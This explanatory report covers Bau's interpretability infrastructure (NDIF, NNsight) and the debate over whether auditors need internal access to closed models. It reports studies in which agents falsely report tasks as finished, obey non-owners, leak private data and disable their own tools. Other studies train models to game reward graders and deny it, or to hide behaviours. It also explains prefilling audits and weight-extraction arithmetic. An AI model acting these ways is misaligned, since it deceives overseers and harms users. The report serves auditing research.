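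vLLM-Lens, released through a UK government GitHub account, is meant for people who already have a cluster. Its developers tested it by recording hidden states from one layer while a 30-billion-parameter OPT model wrote 1,000 responses. In that test, vLLM-Lens was 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of NNsight 0.6.3 and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers also used 16 H100s to run three lie-detection probes on 371 examples with the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5, which took under four and a half minutes.

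The developers had optimised vLLM-Lens on the same cluster they used for the tests, which they acknowledge may have favoured it. In a provisional test, an unreleased version of NNsight matched the speed of vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. They didn't test NDIF's remote service. They also report that NNsight's intervention graph was hard to debug.

Their own tool is less flexible because it works only with the hidden states between layers. Without added code, it couldn't select individual attention heads, as the function-vector experiments required, or change the three neurons in the NNsight example. It is good for running probes on a very large model, but less useful for working out how the model produces an answer.

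All these tools require whoever runs the model to have its weights. NDIF can host models from Meta or Mistral, but it gives no access to the internals of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation, since the most capable models are often closed. NDIF makes open models cheaper to study, but access to closed models depends on their developers. The team encourages those developers to offer the same kind of system themselves.

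## What kind of access does the lab ask for?

Bau asks the developers of closed models to let outsiders inspect and change a model's calculations while the weights stay with the developer or a host it trusts. Researchers could then do to a closed model what NDIF users already do to Llama 3.1 405B, without holding a copy. Bau and his co-authors now call this computational transparency. It is a kind of structured access, which means controlled use of a model without possession of its weights. Bucknall and Trager proposed structured access for outside research in 2023.

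### The argument of 2024

In *The Right Kind of Openness for AI*, Bau (2024) calls the choice between open and closed AI a false one. He shares the concern of closed-model advocates about misuse and stolen weights, but disputes their implication that hiding the internals is the only protection. He also agrees with advocates of open models, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about the benefits of transparency and competition, though he writes that they are wrong to assume publishing weights guarantees them. Bau thinks both camps neglect a deeper problem, which is that training has produced systems far more complex than any earlier software and nobody has examined what is in them.

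Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, a memo from that July, turned this into a case for the lab's own infrastructure. The argument of the two texts comes down to four premises:

1. Beyond a superficial level, nobody understands what large models compute.
2. Society will meet problems with these models that nobody foresaw, and it needs many independent people who can investigate them.
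3. Closed models come with interfaces that hide the internals, which shuts those people out.
4. Publishing the weights lets them in, but nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be harmful.

Bau concludes that outsiders should be able to work on the calculations without taking custody of the weights.

The second premise explains the word "resilient" in the memo's title. Bau defines resilience as sustained adaptability to challenges that nobody anticipated, and distinguishes it from reliability and robustness. He says most safety work tests for kinds of failure that people can already name. He wants a lasting community of scientists and companies to audit models and keep studying them after release, instead of each model passing a single audit.

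His example for the fourth premise is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI published. People used it to make deepfake pornography and sexual abuse images of children, and the company can't reverse the damage because so many copies exist. A host that kept the only copy could update or withdraw the model for everyone at once.

The example shows that release is irreversible, but how much that matters depends on what the model can do. Bau doesn't say how dangerous a model must be before its weights should stay private. He doesn't oppose all releases, either. He writes that neither strategy needs to be ruled out, and NDIF's first job is to host models whose weights are already public.

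A possible objection to the third premise is that users can already see how many newer models reach their answers, because these models write out their reasoning first. In a second interview with Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau said that the written reasoning is one more output of the network. He considers it worth auditing, but a model may use English words with meanings of its own. Developers also train models not to produce offensive text, which can keep a bias out of the written reasoning without removing it from the calculation.

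Bau's language on the first premise has varied. In March 2024 he called the field "pitifully unequipped" to understand AI. He was more hopeful in an undated remark in Northeastern Global News' *David Bau in the Press*, telling a journalist that people would take recent findings as evidence that the black box is "not totally opaque". The two statements are compatible, and the argument depends only on the weaker claim that much remains unexplained.

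### Closed, open-parameter and open-inference AI

The most exact statement of the proposal is *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, which Bau, McGrath and two colleagues wrote in March 2025 in response to the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. The paper divides a model into its training, its parameters (the weights) and its inference, meaning the calculations the model makes when someone uses it. It then compares three ways of offering the model.

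| | Closed | Open-parameter | Open-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their examples | OpenAI, Anthropic | Meta, DeepSeek | The NDIF standard |
| Training details | Private | Private | Private |
| Parameters | Private | Public | Private |
| Calculations during use | Private | Public | Open to users inside the host's system |
| Can outsiders copy the model? | No | Yes | No, if the safeguards hold |

The last cell depends on the host. A user who can read every internal value could in principle read the weights too, so the memo proposes contracts that forbid extracting them and limits on how much data leaves the system. Suppose a host held an 810 GB model, the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and capped all users' downloads at a combined 2 GB a day. Someone who used the entire allowance would still need 405 days to copy the weights, and an attentive host should notice in that time.

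The cap also restricts honest users. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 405B contains 16,384 numbers, and the model has 126 layers, so at two bytes per number the states for one eight-token sentence take up about 33 MB. Under the cap, all users together could download the full set of states for only about 60 such sentences a day. Bau answers that users don't need to download the states, because NNsight can run the analysis on the server. That works for experiments like causal tracing, which need to return only one number for each restored state. However, the host must supply more computing power, and Bau and colleagues accept that researchers and companies would need enough of it inside the system.

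They write that NDIF demonstrates a technical path to transparency without copying. So far it has demonstrated the transparency, but not that it can prevent copying. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B elsewhere, so nobody has a reason to steal it from NDIF, and the service's record is little evidence of how well it would protect weights that aren't public.

A company that builds on a closed model may also be reluctant to trust the model's developer with its data and methods, because the developer could become a competitor. Bau therefore suggests hosts that compete with neither side, starting with the service funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). In the long run, he imagines a network of hosts, some with special protection for closed weights.

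### The comparison with AOL

In the submission, Bau and his co-authors compare today's closed AI companies to AOL, which sold internet access to millions of Americans in the late 1990s. They put its value at $350 billion and say it seemed to have a stranglehold on the industry. They argue that AOL fell because it assumed whoever controlled access would dominate, while Google, Amazon and Meta won by organising the open web's content and making it understandable. They say OpenAI and Anthropic are now repeating AOL's mistake by selling access to models whose internals no one understands.

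Bau worked on Internet Explorer and later at Google, so he saw this history from the winning side. But the analogy uses "interpretability" in two senses. Google helped people find pages that other people had written, which is different from explaining the calculations of a machine that nobody understands. Google also kept its ranking system secret. The nearest equivalent to Google's search in AI might be a product that makes a model's answers easier to use, which a closed company can build as well as anyone.

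AOL also declined for other reasons, most obviously because its customers switched from dial-up to broadband. And some companies, such as Apple with the iPhone, have kept tight control of their products and done very well.

The submission also matches the two histories inconsistently. The text likens NDIF's partial openness to that of the web, where a site's server code stays secret but anyone can read the code sent to their browser. But the caption to its diagram pairs the open web with open-parameter AI, since both allow copying. The caption seems more accurate, because people who built on the web didn't have to work inside the site owner's system, under the owner's supervision. Bau and colleagues recognise the problem when they ask for "a stable and neutral access structure" to protect businesses that rely on open inference. If the web succeeded because nobody needed permission, its history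 is at least as good an argument for published weights as for hosted access.

### From public safety to national competition

The 2024 memo is about misuse, accountability and unforeseen dangers. The 2025 submission argues for understanding AI mainly so that the United States doesn't lose its lead. Bau and colleagues compare interpretability to biochemistry, arguing that the leading drug companies succeed because they understand genes and chemistry in detail instead of guessing at medicines. They expect the most valuable knowledge in future models to be what people don't already know. Their main example is the chess program AlphaZero. Researchers extracted new concepts from it and taught them to grandmasters, one of whom later became world champion.

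In the submission, Bau and colleagues argued that competition from China made open access urgent. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI had released reasoning models earlier, which Bau and colleagues called superior, but it gave no access to their internals. Research on how such models reason had therefore concentrated on R1. Bau and colleagues warned that China's open community would beat the closed American one if this continued, and wrote that Meta was the only American company releasing large models openly. The claim about Meta is now out of date, since OpenAI later released the open-weight gpt-oss-20B, which NDIF hosts.

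The argument from China creates a tension that the 2024 case didn't have, because if published weights gave DeepSeek its advantage with researchers, American companies could match it most directly by publishing theirs. Bau and colleagues reject that because rivals would copy the models. Their argument therefore depends on hosted access attracting about as much research as a free download does, and they offer no evidence that it would. A researcher who downloads a model can run it anywhere, keep it for years and tell nobody what the experiment is.

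They also write that, with the right tools, "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". This is a much stronger claim than saying that computational transparency makes every calculation visible. Researchers have had all of GPT-J's weights since 2021, but Hernandez and colleagues still found no simple map for how it recalls a company's chief executive.

The change of emphasis suited the readers. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by describing a race for "global dominance", and the submission's title also uses the word "dominance". The change doesn't seem to reflect a lasting shift in Bau's priorities. When he explained the lab's aims at NeurIPS in December 2025, he asked whether people will still know and understand things in a world full of capable AI, and whether using it will "make us all dumb". He didn't mention national competition. The lab's undated policy page, *Creating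 Resilience in AI*, calls for a "culture of power over AI", in which people have the right, responsibility and expectation to control it. On that view, access is partly a question of who governs AI, apart from any discoveries that access leads to.

The submission's co-authors include Tom McGrath, chief scientist of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability; Sarah Schwettmann, chief scientist of Transluce, a nonprofit that audits AI systems under contract; and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who runs a research group at MIT. They are experts in what such research requires, and several of them would benefit from the funding and access they recommend.

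### The recommendations and the Action Plan

Bau and colleagues made three recommendations. The government published its plan four months later. Readers can compare the recommendations with the plan in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in a collection of AI policy documents.

| Recommendation, March 2025 | Nearest measures in the plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sustained funding for interpretability research, including NDIF | A programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
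| A working group on interpretability and control standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | NIST guidelines for evaluating AI, and meetings on evaluation at least twice a year under CAISI, which is part of NIST |
| Computing power from NSF and the departments of energy and defence, reserved for interpretability | More computing, models and data for researchers in general, through the National AI Research Resource |

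The first row is the closest match. The plan's section on interpretability starts from the observation that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model risky to use in defence. It doesn't mention NDIF. The subject changes in the second row, because the working group would have set standards for seeing inside a model, while an evaluation can treat the model as a black box.

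The plan favours published weights and calls them essential for academic research. It lets developers choose between open and closed release and includes no equivalent of open inference.

None of this shows that the submission influenced the plan, since other people, including the head of Anthropic, were also recommending investment in interpretability at the time. There is evidence that the submission reached other policy writers. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites it for the idea of a NIST working group, which its author thought could develop ways to measure interpretability. The memo also suggests that federal agencies should prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI.

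That suggestion would give companies a reason to change, which the submission mostly lacks. Bau and colleagues want computational transparency to be uniform across American AI, but none of their three recommendations would require a company to provide it. The 2024 memo relies on companies' self-interest, on the grounds that outside developers will invest more in building on a model they can inspect and control. The lab's texts contain no data on whether this commercial benefit would outweigh a company's worries about secrecy.

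### A public alternative

Governments could avoid the need for a company's consent by running models themselves. Vincent, Bau and colleagues proposed this in *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), before the lab's other policy texts. They define public AI as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. Public AI might be a public option for chatbots, a national agency, or something like a library that helps people use many models. They compare its possible value for research to that of CERN, the European physics laboratory.

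The later concern with internals already appears in the paper. Vincent and colleagues observe that experts who could evaluate proprietary models often can't see inside them, and that outsiders may misread a model's outputs when they don't know, for instance, which filters a company applies to prompts. They concede that transparency can conflict with safety for some models, and suggest degrees of transparency overseen by public auditors.

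Their approach to misuse is different, though. They distinguish governing how a model is made, which public AI emphasises, from monitoring how people use it. Open inference relies heavily on monitoring, since the host watches what users do and limits what they download.

Public AI would also be expensive, and Vincent and colleagues say its biggest risk is irrelevance. Few people will use a public model unless it can compete with private ones, though even a little-used model could serve as a platform for science and help officials learn how AI works. NDIF is more modest because it only hosts models that others have trained.

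Two of the 2023 authors, Joshua Tan and Nicholas Vincent, developed the idea without Bau. In *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), they and their colleagues argue that published weights are useless to anyone who can't afford to run them. Bau had made a similar argument for NDIF. They want public money for running and adapting models as well as for training them.

They also describe problems with company-controlled access. The company can monitor auditors and cut them off, and researchers often can't tell which version of a model they are testing. This is awkward for Bau's case, because he thinks hosted access adds safety by letting the host withdraw or update a model. If a host updates a model halfway through a study, researchers may not be able to repeat the first half. A neutral host could keep old versions for approved research, but it would then have to decide whether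 scientists should still have access to a version withdrawn as dangerous.

### Fully open models and the case for closed ones

Some researchers want more access than Bau asks for. In *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), the research institute Ai2 argues for releasing a model's training data, code and checkpoints along with its weights, as it does with its Olmo models. In one of its examples, researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make models seem to improve more than they have. In another, researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used the Olmo models and their training data to study demographic bias in clinical uses.

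Open inference wouldn't have been enough for the first study, because it leaves the training data private. Experiments on a model's internals might show how it reaches the answer to a test question, but they couldn't establish that a reworded copy of the question was in its training data. James Landay says more generally in Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* that companies would have to hand over the data before outsiders could properly test or reproduce their work.

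The lab's own research also depends on this kind of openness. For its experiment on models given little practice at copying, it had to train two models from scratch on known text. But a fully open model is as hard to withdraw once released as Stable Diffusion, and Ai2 doesn't address misuse in its essay. Full openness makes sense where the danger is low and researchers want to know how training produced a behaviour, while open inference suits models whose owners won't release the weights.

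According to Bau, developers argue for closure because of the risks of misuse and theft of weights, and he calls both concerns justified. His memo adds concerns about intellectual property and secrecy. Open inference protects against theft if the host is secure. It protects less well against misuse, because a user who can change hidden states might also switch off a model's refusals. The host would therefore have to choose or watch its users carefully, so open inference can't be as free of gatekeepers as the web, which Bau and colleagues take as their model.

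Some people who work on auditing support a similar compromise. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Carly Tryens, writing for the auditing organisation AVERI, called for deep and secure access through an enclave, a protected system in which auditors can work, as a "middle ground" between sharing everything and sharing nothing. AVERI also endorsed an Illinois law that will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from January 2028. Enclave access would go to a few auditors with a defined task, while Bau wants this kind of access for a much larger group, including scientists who don't yet know what they are looking for.

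## Does outside scrutiny need a frontier model's internals?

Bau's argument for hosted access depends on two claims. The first is that outsiders can't examine a model properly if they see only its outputs. The second is that they need to see inside frontier models, the most capable of their time, most of which are closed. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, because what researchers learn from open-weight models might also hold for closed ones.

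### The case that outputs aren't enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument for the first claim in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Bau is one of the 21 authors, but he contributed only high-level feedback and guidance. They define an audit as a structured evaluation that looks for risks and checks a system against set criteria. They distinguish five kinds of access.

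| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input | Test sets and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any calculation on the model, run by a host that keeps the weights | Gradients, interventions, fine-tuning |
| White-box | The weights | The same methods, plus the ability to copy the model |
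| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to the data or to a decision |

De facto white-box access is close to what Bau later called open inference.

An auditor who can only query a model can prove a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but can't rule out failures because there are far too many possible inputs to try. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output, which is often much faster than guessing. Changing hidden states directly may expose failures that are hard to trigger with text. Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that safety training suppressed but didn't remove.

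Casper and colleagues' example of what interpretability adds is less convincing. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users who have said they are conservative or liberal. Testing outputs can't rule this out, because it can only collect cases where the model doesn't pander. But if no classifier could distinguish the two kinds of user from the model's hidden states, the model would have no basis for treating them differently. This logic is sound, but a model that can follow a conversation will normally represent what the user has just said, so the classifier will usually succeed. That success wouldn't show that the model panders, because a model may contain information without using it. Changing the user's stated politics in the prompt would test for pandering more directly, and it needs no special access.

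Testing outputs also has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The same test works on models of any design, and its results show how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access also carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, which is a question for experiments.

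### What the lab found from outputs

Two of the lab's own studies found serious problems without using hidden states. The first, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), tried to list every topic a model refuses to discuss. A fixed set of test questions can't do this, because it covers only the topics its writers thought of.

Their method relies on prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. The researchers start the model on a list of sensitive topics, then use each new topic to start another list. Because the prefilled words might lead the model to name topics it wouldn't refuse to discuss, they check each topic separately by having the model write six requests about it and then answer them. They keep the topic if the model refuses at least half the time.

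The team first tested the method on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published safety data cover 36 topics. The method found 30 of them within 1,000 prompts, according to the paper's detailed results, although the abstract gives 31. Asking the model for its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so the new method offered little advantage on this model.

The method was much more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that DeepSeek trained to reason before it answers. It found refusals on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as Taiwan, human rights and protests, which direct questions had missed. Llama itself didn't refuse those topics. When DeepSeek's model refused, it nearly always skipped its written reasoning, but it also did so for many harmless short answers. Forcing it to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions produced only three refusals,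 so the missing reasoning was mostly a symptom of refusal rather than a cause.

None of this required the weights. The team was able to run the same search on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, because Anthropic's programming interface allowed prefilling. They report that the interfaces for OpenAI, Gemini and Grok didn't. For this kind of audit, the obstacle was a missing interface feature, which a company could add without exposing its model's internals. But the method can't establish whether a developer intended a refusal. Rager and colleagues say that would take access to the training data.

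The second study, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), tested agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act as well as write. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents and trying to make them fail. The agents had email accounts, stored memories and control of their own virtual computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed one.

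The team describes eleven cases of failure. Agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Some reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they hadn't. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without checking that the secret was gone. The team also describes several unsuccessful attempts to make agents misbehave, including one in which an agent refused to help with a forged email.

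Many of these failures depend on how the model, its tools and the people around it interact, so a study of the model alone could easily miss them. This kind of testing is well suited to showing that a weakness exists, because one example is enough. But eleven chosen cases don't show how often agents fail, and researchers can't tell from conversations and logs what calculation inside the model led to a bad decision. Shapira and colleagues make no claims about the models' internal representations.

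### Searching for a hidden objective

Neither study examined a model trained to hide something. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit the quirks of reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, and to deny doing so. Four teams who hadn't been told about this hidden objective tried to discover it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that received the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

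The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't isolate the value of internals, because the three teams also had training data. Someone who finds documents about flawed graders in that data has a strong clue without examining any hidden states. One team's failure is also weak evidence that the task was impossible without this access.

In fact, the secret could leak out through the model's text. In one black-box technique, the auditor writes a passage that describes the assistant's odd behaviour in the third person and has the model complete it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that this revealed information about the quirks in 11.4% of samples from the original model. If the samples were independent, an auditor who took 20 would have had a 91% chance of at least one useful hit:

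1 − (1 − 0.114)²⁰ ≈ 0.91

The auditor would still have to recognise it among the other samples.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built an open-weight copy of the model from Llama-3.3-70B, and the technique almost never worked on it. Having the copy write the user's next message also failed, though this method had revealed something in 1.2% of samples from the original. The copy had extra training to resist questioning, and it also resisted kinds of questioning that training hadn't covered.

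The model's internals looked more promising. The team used a sparse autoencoder and found one feature that became active where the model was exploiting a quirk. But this feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects in the original Llama, and the team already knew what the model was hiding. They didn't repeat the game with new teams and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone discover the secret.

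An AI agent can repeat such an investigation many times, which makes it easier to compare tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent with tools for chatting, analysing data and examining internals. The agent solved Anthropic's game in 13% of attempts when working alone, and many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings solved it in 42%. To compare black-box tools directly with tools that use internals, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B for *AuditBench* (2026). Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and was also trained to deny it. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

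| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Adding an "honesty" vector to hidden states | 22.3% |

Without the second model's help, the three black-box techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training in denial. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group.

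This is the best evidence against the claim that auditors need internals, but it measures how well one small model used each tool. The team found that some tools revealed relevant evidence that the investigator ignored or misread, and a skilled person might have used it better. The best methods were "black-box" in that they needed no hidden states, but they did need more control than many outsiders have over a closed model. Someone using a chat product usually can't remove the chat format or make the model write the user's lines.

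Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) later tested explanations of ordinary behaviour in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They collected surprising behaviours, such as a coding error caused by misleading names in the prompt. For each one, they edited the prompt and measured whether the behaviour changed. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effect of an edit, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading the model's internal values. None of the tools improved its predictions.

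The tools usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never showed that the cause had led to the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such readings are only suggestive, and that researchers should ideally check them by changing the prompt or the internal values. Bau's lab has made the same distinction between observing and intervening since its work on image networks. So the result doesn't count against the kind of access Bau wants, which includes interventions. But Karvonen's team got its correct answers by editing prompts, which anyone who can query a model can do.

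Most of the behaviours were also simple. Anthropic uses similar tools to investigate harder questions, such as whether a model knew that its code was concealing misbehaviour. Editing a prompt may not settle that, and a model trained to hide its knowledge may not answer honestly. The case for access to internals is strongest here, because hidden states can provide evidence that outputs don't. So far there is little proof that the tools answer such questions reliably, partly because researchers rarely know the right answer and so can't check the results against it.

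### Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Even if scrutiny needs internals, models that researchers can download might be enough, and for general science they often are. Todd and colleagues found function vectors in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and their method isn't specific to one company's model. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers used open-weight models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. A weakness found in one model can therefore exist in another whose weights the researchers have never seen.

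Some behaviour, however, may appear only in very large models. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 showed signs of evaluation gaming that smaller models did not. That is a reason to study large models, which NDIF can support, but not necessarily to open closed ones, because GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 both have public weights.

An audit of a particular product is different, because two versions of the same model can behave differently. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its political censorship and found none left in its own tests. Rager and colleagues found that the full-precision version answered the sensitive questions. But when they stored its weights with 8 bits each instead of 16, a common way to save memory, it refused to discuss ten groups of topics that it had discussed at full precision. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the public service had been running the compressed version, and the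 company fixed the problem by April 2025.

If rounding a model's weights can bring back refusals about Tiananmen Square, a clean audit of Llama is weak evidence that Claude lacks a particular fault. Auditing a copy hosted on NDIF has the same limit, because that copy may differ from the one a company sells. Rager and colleagues found the Perplexity fault by testing behaviour, so the case shows that auditors need access to the product itself, but not that they need its internals.

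How much outsiders miss also depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The paper adds that DeepSeek later narrowed the gap, while Meta's Llama 4 disappointed. The estimate is now about two years old, so it doesn't measure the current gap.

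*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. If the lag is five months, the low end of that range, researchers can study a frontier model however they choose, and access to closed models lets them start a few months sooner. If the lag is 22 months, they have no frontier model to study, and companies may release several generations of models before anyone outside can examine the internals of a comparable one.

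A short lag also weakens one of Bau's reasons for keeping weights private. If anyone can download an equally capable model five months later, keeping the weights private delays misuse by about five months. The delay may still help defenders prepare, but one company's secrecy can't prevent the misuse.

### Misuse, secrecy, cost and theft

The main objection to publishing weights is that people will misuse them. Özcan and colleagues emphasise that users can cheaply remove a released model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and sometimes weaken them by accident while training it for a harmless purpose. Licences are hard to enforce. Meta's terms forbid military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but they think waiting for it is dangerous.

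Bau proposes hosted access, which protects against copying but could still let a user switch off a model's refusals. A host could block harmful outputs, but a researcher who studies refusal may need to see the model fail to refuse. Approving projects individually would help, though it would make access less open.

Trade secrets raise a different problem, because a company can lose one without losing its weights. Hidden states may reveal design choices, and access to training data or internal tests reveals much more. Casper and colleagues reply that financial auditors already handle such information under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. They suggest that a developer's own staff may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly recruit them. Confidentiality agreements and conflict rules work for a small number of auditors whom a regulator can punish, but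 they are harder to apply to thousands of academics, some of whom will later work for a competitor. Bau would have neutral hosts stand between the parties, but such hosts can't stop users from remembering what they learned.

Someone also has to pay for the computers that run the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB, so it needs at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB each. Bau proposes that many researchers share one copy, which makes each experiment cheaper. The host must still pay for the machines, though, and a closed developer could use them to serve paying customers instead. His memo contains no budget for hosting closed models. Testing through an ordinary interface costs the developer much less, which may be why companies prefer it.

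Bau relies on limiting how much data leaves the host to prevent theft of the weights. If all users together could download 10 GB a day, copying the 2,000 GB model at full precision would take 200 days. Copying it at 8 bits per weight would take 100 days, and at 4 bits it would take 50. The compressed model might behave somewhat differently, as Perplexity's did, but a thief might well accept that. If ten hosts in Bau's proposed network held the same model and each allowed 10 GB a day, a thief who used all ten could copy the 4-bit version in five days. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole network.

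Forbidding users to download weights isn't enough to protect them without a limit on how much data can leave the host. Casper and colleagues warn that users can reconstruct weights from some internal values. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and a user can choose the input and read the output. In two dimensions, the input (1, 0) returns the first column of W and (0, 1) returns the second, so two queries reveal the whole matrix. A real layer needs thousands of inputs, but any linearly independent set of them will work. The limit still helps because the outputs have to leave the host, and together they contain at least as many numbers as the matrix.

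The download limit doesn't protect anything small, such as a description of the model's design, which fits in a few pages. Written answers are also small, and a competitor can train its own model to imitate them. At about 4 kilobytes per long answer, a limit of 10 GB a day would allow 2.5 million answers. Companies already run this risk when they sell access to outputs, so open inference doesn't create it, although internal values might make imitation easier. The limit also doesn't stop an employee of the host or an intruder who reaches the servers by another route. Each additional host adds more staff with access and more machines to protect.

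### Who can look inside in 2026?

A developer could let outsiders study a model on site instead of through a remote interface. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms at the company, where evaluators could work directly with the weights but couldn't take them away. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. This arrangement would give evaluators more freedom than most interfaces. But the company would have to make room for each person, and the terms of the visit would determine whether they could access internals.

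They also suggest an option between a visit and an interface, in which the developer gives auditors full access to a mock version of the model and its data. The auditors write and debug their tests on the mock version, then the developer runs the tests on the real one. NNsight users already do something similar when they develop an experiment on a small model and send it to a large one. The auditors would have to trust that the developer ran the tests on the right model.

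Brundage and colleagues want professional auditors to examine whole companies as well as models. They recommend secure access to staff, model internals, training processes, and records of how companies use computing power. They also want auditors to keep updating their findings, since a change to the model can make a report misleading within days. Casper is a co-author, but this proposal is broader than the 2024 paper's because many of the risks it lists, such as poor information security, don't show up in a model's hidden states.

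Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers who granted more access usually did so under private contracts, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor can verify without taking the company's word for it. They place the best current practice at the first level. The second, which they propose as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to non-public information. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible.

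The Illinois law that AVERI endorsed will make companies commission audits from 2028. But if a law that requires audits doesn't specify what the auditor may examine, a company could comply by offering the black-box testing that Casper and colleagues consider inadequate. They also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives regulators and the public unjustified confidence.

No closed developer appears to have adopted an interface like NDIF's. The models that NDIF displayed in April 2026 all had public weights. Commercial interfaces have offered partial access. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights, and Anthropic's prefilling made the audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku possible, but neither feature lets a researcher read or overwrite a hidden state. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that designing an interface flexible enough for auditors and secure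 enough for developers was still an open research problem. NNsight provides much of the flexibility, but testing the security would require a trial with a closed model, and its developer would have to agree.

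## Where have the lab's students and postdocs gone?

Closed developers haven't given outsiders an interface like NDIF's, but they hire people who know how to study a model's internals. Bau's curriculum vitae lists seven postdocs, three of whom have left. Sam Marks went to Anthropic, Chris Wendler to the company World Labs, and Aaron Mueller to a professorship at Boston University. The other four are Natalie Shapira, Gabriele Sarti, Benno Krojer and Sheng-Yu Wang, who was due to join in October 2026.

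Bau also lists eleven PhD students, six students who wrote master's theses and thirteen undergraduates, but he doesn't say what any of them did next, so most of the evidence about where the lab's ideas have spread comes from the three former postdocs.

### The three postdocs who left

Marks finished a PhD in pure mathematics at Harvard in May 2023, then turned to language models as a postdoc under Bau. He was first author of the sparse feature circuits paper, which included a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses by gender. A classifier that detected profession would have given the same answers on the training data, so the team had to look inside the classifier to tell which kind it had. In a forum post, *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, Marks presents this task as a model problem for using interpretability to oversee AI.

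Marks leads a team at Anthropic called Cognitive Oversight. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in its profile *Samuel Marks* that the team wants to oversee AI systems by checking for anything suspicious in the processes behind their behaviour, even when the behaviour itself looks good. One problem the team works on is how to detect lies that are hard to spot from a model's inputs and outputs. This is much the same problem as the classifier's, but in far larger models, and it is the clearest case of an idea moving from the lab to a company.

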